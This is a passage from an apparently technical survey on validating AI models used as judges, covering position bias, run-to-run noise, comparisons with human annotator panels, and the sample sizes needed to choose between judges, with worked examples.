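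Lukassen and colleagues found that the order of the answers hardly affected the verdicts of five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 changed its verdict 35% of the time when the answers were swapped, but that result isn't directly comparable because the test used unusually similar answers. Position bias remains a problem in some cheaper judges. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and all eight changed verdicts when the answers were swapped.

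### Correcting for position changes the ranking of judges

Position bias can make a judge look less skilled than it is. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show this with an extended Bradley–Terry model. It gives each judge a sensitivity, which measures how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality. In simplified form:

log-odds that the first answer wins = sensitivity × (quality of first − quality of second) + position effect

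The full model also includes effects for length and for answers from the judge's own model family.

A judge might pick the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If one answer is better, by enough that the judge would prefer it 73% of the time without this position bias, it wins 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins about 60% of the time. Averaging removes the advantage of the first position, but the judge now appears to respond only weakly to quality.

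When two answers are similar in quality, an estimate that ignores position is about 1 − D² times the judge's true sensitivity. D is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. In the example, D is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, so the estimate is about 36% of the true sensitivity. Showing every pair in both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, does not correct this underestimate.

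Liu and colleagues tested the formula on existing verdicts. In a dataset with 18 judges, they estimated each judge's position effect on one set of questions and its sensitivity on another. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the loss of sensitivity closely matched the formula's prediction, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 after the correction. But the corrected sensitivity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was zero. It chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when given the same pairs in both orders.

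Adding the position effect changed which judges ranked in the bottom three on three of four datasets (65,208 verdicts in total). On UltraFeedback, for example, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th out of 20. A developer who drops the least sensitive judges would therefore drop different ones after the correction. The top of the ranking can be more stable. In the 18-judge dataset, the seven most sensitive judges kept their order.

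The correction can also change how the judges rank models. On MT-Bench, it moved GPT-4 past Claude-v1 into first place, where human votes also put it. With only six models, this one swap raised rho with the human ranking from 0.94 to 1. The corrected scores predicted individual human votes only slightly better. There is stronger evidence that the correction describes the judges themselves better, because it reduced log loss in predicting their verdicts on new questions by 14% to 23%.

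High sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a judge agrees with people. Liu and colleagues infer the models' quality from the judges' own verdicts, so judges with the same unusual preferences could all look sensitive and still disagree with human raters.

### Noise from running the same judge again

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes a judge's consistency with itself from its agreement with other judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured self-consistency and agreement between judges on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, using four judges and ten models. Ayyagari kept the answers the same, set the temperature to 0 and repeated the procedure ten times.

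Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent judge, with two runs disagreeing on 0.13% of Arena-Hard verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest disagreement rate, 9.7% on AlpacaEval. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, had a rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons, but on the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

Ayyagari suspects technical causes, such as small rounding differences when a server processes several requests together, but didn't test them. The experiment didn't prevent the servers from reusing stored verdicts, which would make a judge look steadier than it is and might explain part of Haiku's result. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Haiku had a reliability of 0.935 on MT-Bench, slightly below the average of 0.944, so a judge's stability may not carry over to a different set-up.

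Most of this noise cancels out when a ranking combines hundreds of verdicts. Gemini's top three and top five each contained the same models in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable. On Arena-Hard, more than half of all pairs of its runs had different models in their top threes.

Even a ranking that barely changes when repeated may not separate neighbouring models. Ayyagari repeatedly drew new random samples from the requests and runs, and recorded how often the higher-ranked model stayed ahead. If it stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of samples, the two models counted as inseparable. The ten models form nine neighbouring pairs, and Gemini failed to separate six of them on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval. Across all the judges, the number of inseparable pairs ranged from two to seven.

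Running the judge more often would hardly help separate closely matched models, because the main obstacle is the limited number of requests. When Ayyagari removed the rerun noise from the calculation, five to seven of the nine pairs on Arena-Hard were still inseparable. Separating them takes more requests, whichever judge compares them.

### Disagreement between judges

Changing the judge altered the rankings more than repeating the test did. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's tau between two judges' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.87, while two runs of the same judge had an average tau of at least 0.90. The lowest value, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, means these two judges ordered about 13 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Agreement was higher on AlpacaEval, where tau ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 among the three judges that completed it.

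The Arena-Hard values may exaggerate the disagreement. A length limit cut off at least about 13% of the models' answers, and the judges may have treated unfinished answers differently. The baseline model's answer also came first in every comparison, so differences in position bias could have affected the results.

Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. In one disputed case, Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. Self-preference could explain this, but so could the unfinished answers. The study collected no human votes, so it can't show which judge was closer to people's preferences.

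## The alternative annotator test and Judge's Verdict: comparing a judge with a panel of people

When two judges disagree, only human labels can show which is closer to people's preferences, but people also disagree with each other. Two procedures published in 2025 account for this by comparing how well a judge matches the members of a human panel with how well the members match each other.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

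Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test of whether a language model may replace the human annotators of a given dataset. The test needs at least three annotators, and Calderon and colleagues recommend having them label 50 to 100 items.

The first step is to set one annotator aside. For each item, the researcher checks how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and how well the judge's label does. With verdicts or other categories, the match is the share of remaining annotators who chose the same label. With numerical ratings, it depends on the distance from their ratings. This gives two figures:

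judge's share = items on which the judge matches the rest at least as well as the person / all items

person's share = items on which the person matches the rest at least as well as the judge / all items

Items on which the two match equally well count towards both shares. The judge wins if the person's share exceeds its own by less than an allowance, ε, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the result. The test statistic is

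t = (person's share − judge's share − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, each of which is 1, 0 or −1. If t is clearly negative, the judge wins against that annotator. The researcher repeats the test for every annotator, correcting for running several related tests, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

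The allowance, ε, reflects the lower cost of a judge's labels. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 when the judge would replace crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each pick the better answer in 100 pairs, without ties. All three agree on 62 pairs, and the judge disagrees with them on 15 of those. On the other 38 pairs, one person is outvoted: Ann on 14, Ben on 20 and Cara on 4. The judge sides with the majority on 9 of Ann's 14, 13 of Ben's 20 and 1 of Cara's 4.

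If we leave out Ann and compare both her and the judge with the other two people, the judge is closer on the 9 pairs where it sided with them against her. Ann is closer on the 15 pairs where the judge disagreed with all three people. They tie on the remaining 76 pairs.

| Left out | Judge closer | Equally close | Person closer | Judge's share | Person's share | t with ε = 0.2 | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
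| Ann | 9 | 76 | 15 | 85% | 91% | −2.86 | Yes |
| Ben | 13 | 72 | 15 | 85% | 87% | −3.39 | Yes |
| Cara | 1 | 84 | 15 | 85% | 99% | −1.59 | No |

After the correction, the judge needs a t below about −2 to beat an annotator. It beats two of the three, so it passes. With an ε of 0.1, the t values would be −0.82, −1.51 and 1.06, so the judge would not beat any annotator.

This judge agrees with one person on 67% of pairs, while two people agree with each other on 75%. A judge can therefore pass while being noticeably worse than the people it replaces. The allowance is largest for experts, whose labels researchers usually have the most reason to trust.

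### Ten datasets, including MT-Bench

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and a small Mistral model. Two datasets contain images, which only four of the models could process. The results below are for simple prompts without examples.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
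| WAX | Name the relationship between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare two conversations with chatbots | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes/no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Identify opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
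| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Guess a review's star rating | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Describe skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

That makes 25 passes in 56 attempts. When the prompt included four labelled examples, some models also passed on SummEval, so at least one model passed on each of the ten datasets except MT-Bench.

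GPT-4o's results show that a judge's agreement rate alone doesn't determine whether it passes the test. GPT-4o passed on WAX despite matching the majority label on only 38% of items, because two crowdworkers gave the same label only 33% of the time. It failed on MT-Bench, where it matched the majority on 68% of comparisons.

MT-Bench is also the only one of the ten datasets in which people chose between two chatbots' answers. The failure there seems to contradict the earlier finding that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, but it is better evidence that the test's 120 comparisons are too few for this task than that GPT-4o was unfit for it. Each annotator labelled only about 82 of the 120. By a rough calculation, a judge exactly as good as the annotators would still fail against any one annotator a quarter to a third of the time. When asked to reason first, GPT-4o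 came close to passing, winning against 40% of the annotators on average in random subsets of the data.

A judge can pass the test on a whole dataset and still fail on parts of it. On Lesion, all the models passed the test on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On LGBTeen, every model failed on four of the ten qualities that the annotators assessed.

To rank judges, Calderon and colleagues average the judge's share over all annotators to get the average advantage probability, which is 85% in the example above. This measure usually ranks judges much as accuracy does, with a Kendall's tau of 0.92 on tasks with categories. On SummEval, however, the order was nearly reversed. Mistral came first with an average advantage probability of 0.62, though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but an average advantage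 probability of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to uneven labels. If most summaries get similar ratings, a judge that always gives a typical rating will often be closer to the panel than one that can tell good summaries from bad but uses the scale differently.

### A version for changing panels

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person to test the judge against that person. Many datasets have neither. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes all three inventors of the original test, removes these requirements.

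Their version draws three human labels for each item, computes Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three labels with the judge's, and computes alpha again. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The judge passes if alpha stays above the following limit in at least 95% of samples:

lowest acceptable alpha = human alpha − 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If people reach an alpha of 0.60, the panel with the judge must stay above 0.56. The allowed drop shrinks as people agree more, whereas the original test sets its allowance by the type of annotator.

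Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. In 49 of those 71, adding the judge raised the panel's agreement. When each judge used its best prompt out of up to five, the passes rose to 95, or 47%. Some of that increase may be luck, because a judge with several prompts has more chances to pass.

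The photographs in one dataset, CIFAR-10H, have known correct labels, so we can check whether the test accepts the right judges. People labelled 94% of the photographs correctly on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is strong evidence that the test works for recognising objects, where people share a clear standard.

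The test is harder to apply to preferences because human alpha was below 0.2 in most of the datasets where people chose between generated outputs. Simulations by Omar and colleagues showed that a judge answering at random can start to pass when human alpha falls below 0.1, because the allowance becomes so generous. They recommend using the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above, which rules out most of their own preference data. The test also can't be used on Chatbot Arena's votes, because it needs at least three labels per item and Arena normally collects one.

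### Judge's Verdict: distance from the human average

Han and colleagues had 54 judges score answers against a reference answer as wrong, partly right or right. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 judges achieved this. Han and colleagues then converted each judge's mean kappa with the three annotators into a z-score:

z = (judge's mean kappa − mean kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

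Judges with a z between −1 and 1 count as "human-like", and those above 1 as "super-consistent". Of the 36 judges left after the correlation filter, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent, so 27 of the original 54 passed. The filter did not change which judges passed, because all 18 that it removed had z-scores below −2.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Published z-score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
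| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| Bagel 34B | 0.804 | 1.01 | Super-consistent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.798 | 0.61 | Human-like |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.780 | −0.04 | Human-like |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | −1.55 | Failed |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.720 | −1.85 | Failed |

The published z-scores don't fit the human average of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa below that average but a positive z-score, and the z-scores cross zero at a kappa of about 0.78. Han and colleagues explain that the human average shifts depending on which judge joins the group, but their formula uses only the kappas between people, which adding a judge doesn't change. The z-scores imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. If they were recalculated with that deviation and an average of 0.801, only 11 to 16 judges would pass instead of 27.

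A more serious problem is that the standard deviation comes from just three pairs of people, so one annotator who differs from the other two makes the test much easier to pass. If the three kappas between people are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the standard deviation is 0.008, and a judge with a kappa of 0.78 gets a z-score of −2.4 and fails. If they are 0.76, 0.76 and 0.88, the average is still 0.80 but the standard deviation is 0.057, so the same judge gets −0.35 and counts as human-like.

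### Judges that agree with people more than people do

Five of the 54 judges had a mean kappa above 0.801. Han and colleagues suggest that these judges may identify the right score more reliably than a single person, or that they may miss subtleties that lead people to disagree. They conclude that their benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations. The largest lead is also only 0.012, about one standard error for a kappa based on 1,994 answers.

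As in the MT-Bench example, a judge that usually sides with the majority can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their measure always gives the majority label, or the average rating on a numerical scale. On this view, a judge labelled super-consistent is just closer to that ideal.

A judge that follows the majority helps a developer who needs one verdict per pair, but a researcher who wants to know how opinions vary would lose that information by replacing people with such a judge. For this kind of research, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which a judge also fails if it raises the panel's agreement too much.

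High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If people and the judge both overrate long answers, they will agree more often, and no test based only on human labels can detect the problem.

The way a judge is compared with people can favour the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* points out that researchers may score a judge against the median of all raters but each person against the median of the others, which is less stable because it uses one fewer rater. The alternative annotator test avoids this by comparing the judge and the person with the same remaining annotators.

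### How many people a judge is worth

A developer can't learn from a pass or fail whether a judge could replace one rater or a whole panel. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure of this, rater equivalence, in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. It is the smallest number of people whose combined judgment performs as well as the classifier. They also argue that where people's judgments legitimately differ, researchers should score a classifier against one rater at a time and average the results, rather than against a majority vote.

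Suppose votes split 89–11 on every pair, as in one of the patterns that would fit MT-Bench's human agreement. The majority vote of a panel then matches one further person's vote as follows:

| People on the panel | Agreement with one further person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 5 | 88.6% |
| Very many | 89.4% |

A judge that agrees with single voters 81% of the time is equivalent to one person, and one that agrees 87% of the time is equivalent to a panel of three. A panel of five agrees with single voters less than two percentage points more often than a panel of three, so measuring rater equivalence precisely takes a lot of data for good judges. If people are instead unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, a panel of any size agrees with single voters 81% of the time.

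Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, a January study of how to place advertisements where they fit the surrounding text of a chatbot's answer. They asked 36 people and several models to rate how well different types of advertisement fitted. GPT-5's ratings had a Spearman's rho of about 0.66 with the average human rating. The researchers also compared each person's ratings with the average of the other 35 people's, and GPT-5's ratings tracked that average better than the person's own did in 29 of 36 cases.

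This puts GPT-5 ahead of most individual raters, but it doesn't say how many raters GPT-5 is worth. That depends on how quickly averaging improves human ratings. If q is the correlation between two people's ratings, and all raters are equally good, then

correlation of k people's average with the average of a very large group = √(k × q / (1 + (k − 1) × q))

If q were 0.30, one person would have a correlation of 0.55 with the group, and the average of two people would have 0.68. A judge at 0.66 would then agree with the group slightly less than the average of two people does, even though it beat most individual people. A few careless raters would also make individuals easier to beat without making the judge any better.

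Rater equivalence also depends heavily on how performance is measured. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether AI validators could replace people in checking BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs used to test models' grammar. The validators matched the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, while a panel of five people matched it on 93.4%, so by this measure the validators had a rater equivalence of more than five people.

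But a validator should flag only 5.5% of the pairs, so one that never flagged anything would be right on about 94.5% of them. The AI validators found 9% to 20% of the pairs they should have flagged, while a single person found 47%. Six of the seven AI validators also had a lower F1 than one person. F1 combines the share of such pairs found with the share of flags that were correct. The best validator, Gemini 3.8 Flash, matched one person but not three.

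### Human labels for a baseline

These procedures all need several people to label the same items, which is expensive. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that the 49 studies it covered used a median of three experts to check the judge, and thirteen used none. The shortage can be worse in specialised fields. Experts in old programming languages such as COBOL are scarce, so *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking judges with few human labels.

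To save effort, studies often have everyone rate some of the items and divide the rest among them. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test of answers based on intelligence reports, three analysts each rated the same 100 items and about 50 that the other two did not rate. This produced 250 items for checking the judge, 100 of which could also be used to measure how well the analysts agreed.

In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give in to users' attempts to undermine their answers, people labeled 152 items but overlapped on only 30. Kappa on those 30 was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the judge. The study attributes most of the errors to ambiguous items rather than to the judge. But with 30 items, a kappa near 0.4 is uncertain by about 0.3 either way, so the judge could be clearly better or clearly worse than a person.

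SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), a two-sentence AI-written summary of a research paper with the same title, gives figures for this risk. It reports that when pairs of annotators share only 5% of items, researchers can make the wrong decision about deploying a judge 25% of the time and pick the wrong best judge out of ten 65% of the time (picking at random would be wrong 90% of the time). It recommends an overlap of roughly 25% for judges that aren't borderline cases. Such a short AI summary is weak evidence for these percentages. It also omits how similar the ten judges were, which matters because a wrong choice does little harm if they are nearly equal.

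The general warning is sound. With 1,000 items, a 5% overlap leaves 50 on which to measure how often two people agree. If they agree on 80% of those, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. An overlap of 25% reduces it to 5 points.

### Human labels for choosing between two judges

The alternative annotator test and its successor need only about 100 items because the question they test is coarse, but choosing between two good judges takes far more. Suppose one judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and another on 82%, and a developer has 500 pairs with one human vote each and no ties. Each judge's agreement rate is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way, which is more than the 2-point gap between them.

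Comparing the judges on the same pairs helps somewhat, since only the pairs where they disagree affect which judge comes out ahead. Suppose they disagree on 20% of the 500 pairs, or 100 pairs. The better judge should match the human vote on about 55 of these and the worse judge on about 45, an expected lead of 10. The standard deviation of that lead is also 10, because each of the 100 pairs adds or subtracts one and the standard deviation of the sum is √100. The worse judge will therefore come out ahead about one time in six, and the developer has only a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

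| Pairs on which the two judges differ | Chance that the worse judge leads after 500 labels | Labels for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | about 2,000 |
| 20% | 16% | about 3,900 |
| 31% (independent errors) | 21% | about 6,000 |

The number of labels needed to detect a gap between two judges rises with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a 2-point gap takes about 100 times as many labels as detecting a 20-point gap. JudgeBench has 350 pairs and Calderon and colleagues' version of MT-Bench has 120, both far too few to distinguish judges 2 points apart.

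Developers need far fewer human votes to compare two judges if they run both first and have people vote only on the pairs where the verdicts differ. In the example where the judges differ on 20% of pairs, about 780 votes would be enough, instead of 3,900. These votes show which judge is better but not how often either agrees with people overall, because they leave out the pairs on which the judges agree. Estimating that rate, or correcting a judge's scores with human labels, also requires votes on a random sample of pairs.

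## Software engineering ratings: testing judges where people disagree

An agreement figure for a whole dataset mixes items that nearly everyone judges alike with items that divide people. Elangovan and colleagues separated the two by sorting items by how many people chose the most common label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) applies the same idea to ratings of software and adds controls for ways the comparison itself can favour the AI judge.

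### Splitting items by human agreement

Some of Elangovan and colleagues' clearest results come from MNLI, a dataset in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Five people labelled each of about 10,000 items. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled every item 20 times, and its most common label counted as its verdict. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

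| Items | Share of items | Between people | Between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| At most three agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over all items, the judge looks about as good as a person, but only because its lead on disputed items offsets its shortfall on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues showed in a simulation that even random labels can look good on disputed items. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but a coin flip always matches one of them.

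### The three sets of software ratings

A code summary describes what a piece of code does, and a commit message records what a programmer changed and why. He and colleagues re-analysed ratings from three earlier studies. For each set of ratings, they started with the judge that had performed best in the original study.

| Material | Items | People per item | Criteria | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
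| Summaries of Java and Python code | 1,163 | 3 | Content adequacy, conciseness, fluency | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages | 400 | 6 | How well they explain what changed, and why | GPT-4 |
| Samples of Java code | 124 | 9 | Readability | Mistral Large |

A commit message counted as contested if its ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were at least two points apart. By this definition, 45% of messages were contested on "what" and 50% on "why". All six people gave the same rating to only 8.5% of messages on "what" and 21% on "why".

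Only 3% to 12% of code summaries were contested, which required all three ratings to differ. For readability, a sample was contested if fewer than three of the nine raters chose the median, and just nine of the 124 samples met that definition. The nine raters still disagreed a great deal overall, with an alpha of 0.23. Because the definitions and panel sizes differ, these shares can't be used to tell which kind of material people disagree about most.

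### Why a judge can seem better than people on contested items

Researchers usually compare a judge with a panel's median or majority rating, which is easier to match than one person's rating, as with the MT-Bench votes.

The choice of items can also favour the judge. Researchers call an item contested because panel members disagreed about it, so these are the items on which some members' ratings were least accurate. The judge's rating played no part in the selection, so its errors are no more common on these items than expected from its usual ability.

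An invented example shows both effects. Five people decide whether each of many commit messages is clear. Every message has a right answer, and each person gets it wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. A sixth, equally reliable person takes the judge's place.

| Agreement between | All messages | Split 3–2 | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the five people | 68% | 40% | 100% |
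| One of the five and the majority of the other four | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| The sixth person and the majority of all five | 77% | 68% | 80% |

Over all messages, the sixth person matches the majority 77% of the time, while two people match each other only 68% of the time. A held-out human baseline closes most of this gap. It compares each of the five raters with the majority of the other four, counting a tie as half a match, which raises the human figure to 74%. The remaining 3 points arise because the sixth person is compared with the majority of five raters instead of four.

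The held-out baseline doesn't help with the messages that split the panel 3–2. If we leave out one of the three people in the majority, the other four are tied. If we leave out one of the two in the minority, that person disagrees with three of the others and agrees with one. The five therefore match the other four only 30% of the time, against 68% for the sixth person. Each of the five is wrong on 44% of these messages, because a 3–2 split requires at least two of them to be wrong, while the sixth person is wrong on 20%, as usual.

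Selecting unanimous messages has the opposite effect. The five people agree 100% of the time by definition, but the sixth agrees with them only 80% of the time. Selection must also explain some of the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 on the unanimous MNLI items, so that gap overstates how far the judge falls behind people.

He and colleagues control for the selection effect in two ways. The split-panel control uses one group of people to determine which items are contested and a separate group to provide the ratings for the comparison. In the example, this would bring the five people's figures on contested messages back to 68% and 74%. The human-only control replaces the judge with a held-out person, like the sixth person above, to see whether the same lead appears.

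### The judges against the matched human baseline

The three sets of ratings give nine comparisons: three criteria for each programming language, two for commit messages and one for readability. He and colleagues found that the judge scored below the held-out human baseline in all nine, by 0.03 to 0.30 points of alpha. The gaps for readability and for "why" in commit messages were small enough to be sampling error.

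| Ratings | Between people | Held-out person and median of the others | Judge and panel's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, "what", all | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, "why", all | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, "why", contested | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Readability, all | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Content adequacy (Python), all | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Content adequacy (Python), contested | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.41 |

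GPT-4's apparent lead over people on contested "why" ratings, 0.63 to 0.40, shrinks to a statistically insignificant 0.06 with the held-out baseline and to 0.03 with the split-panel control. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when He and colleagues compared its agreement with individual raters to those raters' agreement with each other, but the selection of items could explain that lead too.

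The held-out baseline made no difference on contested content adequacy, where GPT-4-turbo led people by 0.43 in both languages. In the human-only control, an ordinary member of the panel took the judge's place and looked more "superhuman" than GPT-4-turbo did, leading the other two raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led the same two raters on the same summaries by only 0.26 and 0.30.

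He and colleagues also checked whether selecting items on which people agreed had exaggerated the judges' weakness on them. For commit messages, they selected those on which five people were unanimous and scored the sixth person against the five. The sixth person's alpha was 0.93 on "what" and 0.76 on "why", rather than the 1.00 guaranteed when all six must agree, but GPT-4 was still significantly lower on both. With a similar change for readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement samples fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. GPT-4 therefore seems worse than a person at rating clear-cut commit messages, but the evidence that Mistral Large is worse at rating clear-cut readability samples is weak.

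### Three frontier models

He and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and found no consistent gain over the older judges. By a count from their tables, Opus agreed more closely with the human median than the original judge did in four of the nine comparisons, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 in two each. For the content adequacy of Java summaries, agreement was 0.59 for Opus, 0.58 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.84 for a held-out person.

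They also tried two methods that combine ratings from several copies of a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. CodeVisionary, in which the copies negotiate a joint score, beat the original judge in four comparisons. On readability, it reached 0.52, above the held-out person's 0.40, but the difference was not significant in the main test. SE-Jury, which combines several judging strategies, beat the original judge only on readability.

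This comparison somewhat favours the older judges, because the original studies picked each of them as the best of several on these same ratings, and the newer models used those studies' prompts. Alpha, like kappa, also penalises a judge that is merely harsher than people. GPT-5.5's alpha of −0.01 for the conciseness of Java summaries could partly result from using the scale differently, which a few labelled examples in the prompt might correct.

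### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Tables split by agreement level are awkward for ranking many judges, so He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It compares a judge's ratings with individual people's ratings and needs no median or majority. For each item, one calculates three average distances: P between two people's ratings, J between the judge's rating and a person's, and R between a random rating and a person's. The random rating ignores the item but follows the overall frequency of each score. Then

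weight of an item, w = R − P, or 0 if that is negative

HCA = sum of w × (R − J) / sum of w × (R − P)

A judge scores 0 if it is no closer to people than random ratings are, and 1 if it is as close to people as they are to each other. He and colleagues give an example with three items and a scale from 1 to 5, on which people use every score equally often.

| People's ratings | R | P | Weight | Judge's rating | J |
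|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1.73 | 2.67 | 0 | Any | Irrelevant |

The numerator is 2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 = 2.67 and the denominator is 2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67 = 4.44, so HCA is 0.60. The last item drops out because people disagree on it more than random ratings would. In the real data, contested messages make up half of the "why" ratings but receive only 17% of the weight.

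GPT-4 scored 0.75 on "what" and 0.87 on "why", while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 and 0.76. GPT-4-turbo ranged from 0.29 to 0.66 on code summaries. On the conciseness of summaries, the three frontier models scored between 0.21 and 0.33 for Python but between −0.32 and −0.42 for Java, which is worse than random ratings. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, but people's readability ratings are so scattered that He and colleagues advise against ranking judges on them or treating scores above 1 as superior judgment.

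However, the weights bring back the selection effect. Suppose that half of the messages in the five-person example are clear. The sixth person, who is just as reliable as the others, gets an HCA of only about 0.65, because the heaviest weights go to messages on which the five happened to agree. Without the weights, the sixth person would score exactly 1. The distortion is smaller when some items are easier than others, as in most real data, but a score below 1 still doesn't prove that a judge is worse than a person. HCA is safer for comparing judges with each other, since the same weights apply to all of them.

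### Items with more than one defensible answer

So far, each person has given one rating per item, but a person may find more than one rating reasonable, for instance when a comment could be read as an insult or a joke. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing such a person to choose one can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge.

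Suppose people rate 100 comments, of which 50 are harmless, 20 are toxic and 30 could be either. When people have to choose one answer, they label all 30 ambiguous comments "not toxic". Judge A labels these 30 as harmless and matches people on the rest, so its agreement rate is 100%. Judge B accepts either answer for the 30 but picks "toxic" when it has to choose, so its agreement rate is 70%.

Suppose a company wants to remove every comment that could reasonably be called toxic. If it asks the judges for all defensible answers, judge B flags the same 50 comments that people would, while judge A, which the forced-choice test would have selected, misses 30 of them.

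Collecting more forced-choice votes can't solve this problem. If 70% of people answer "not toxic", that 70% might all consider "toxic" indefensible, or they might all consider it equally reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sets of acceptable answers can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions fully specify what to do when several answers apply. A clearly defined "maybe" option would do this for toxicity, as would a clearly defined tie option for pairwise comparisons.

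They tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. In the published version, with nine models, the judge chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by their method. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity when all defensible answers counted, but ranked seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

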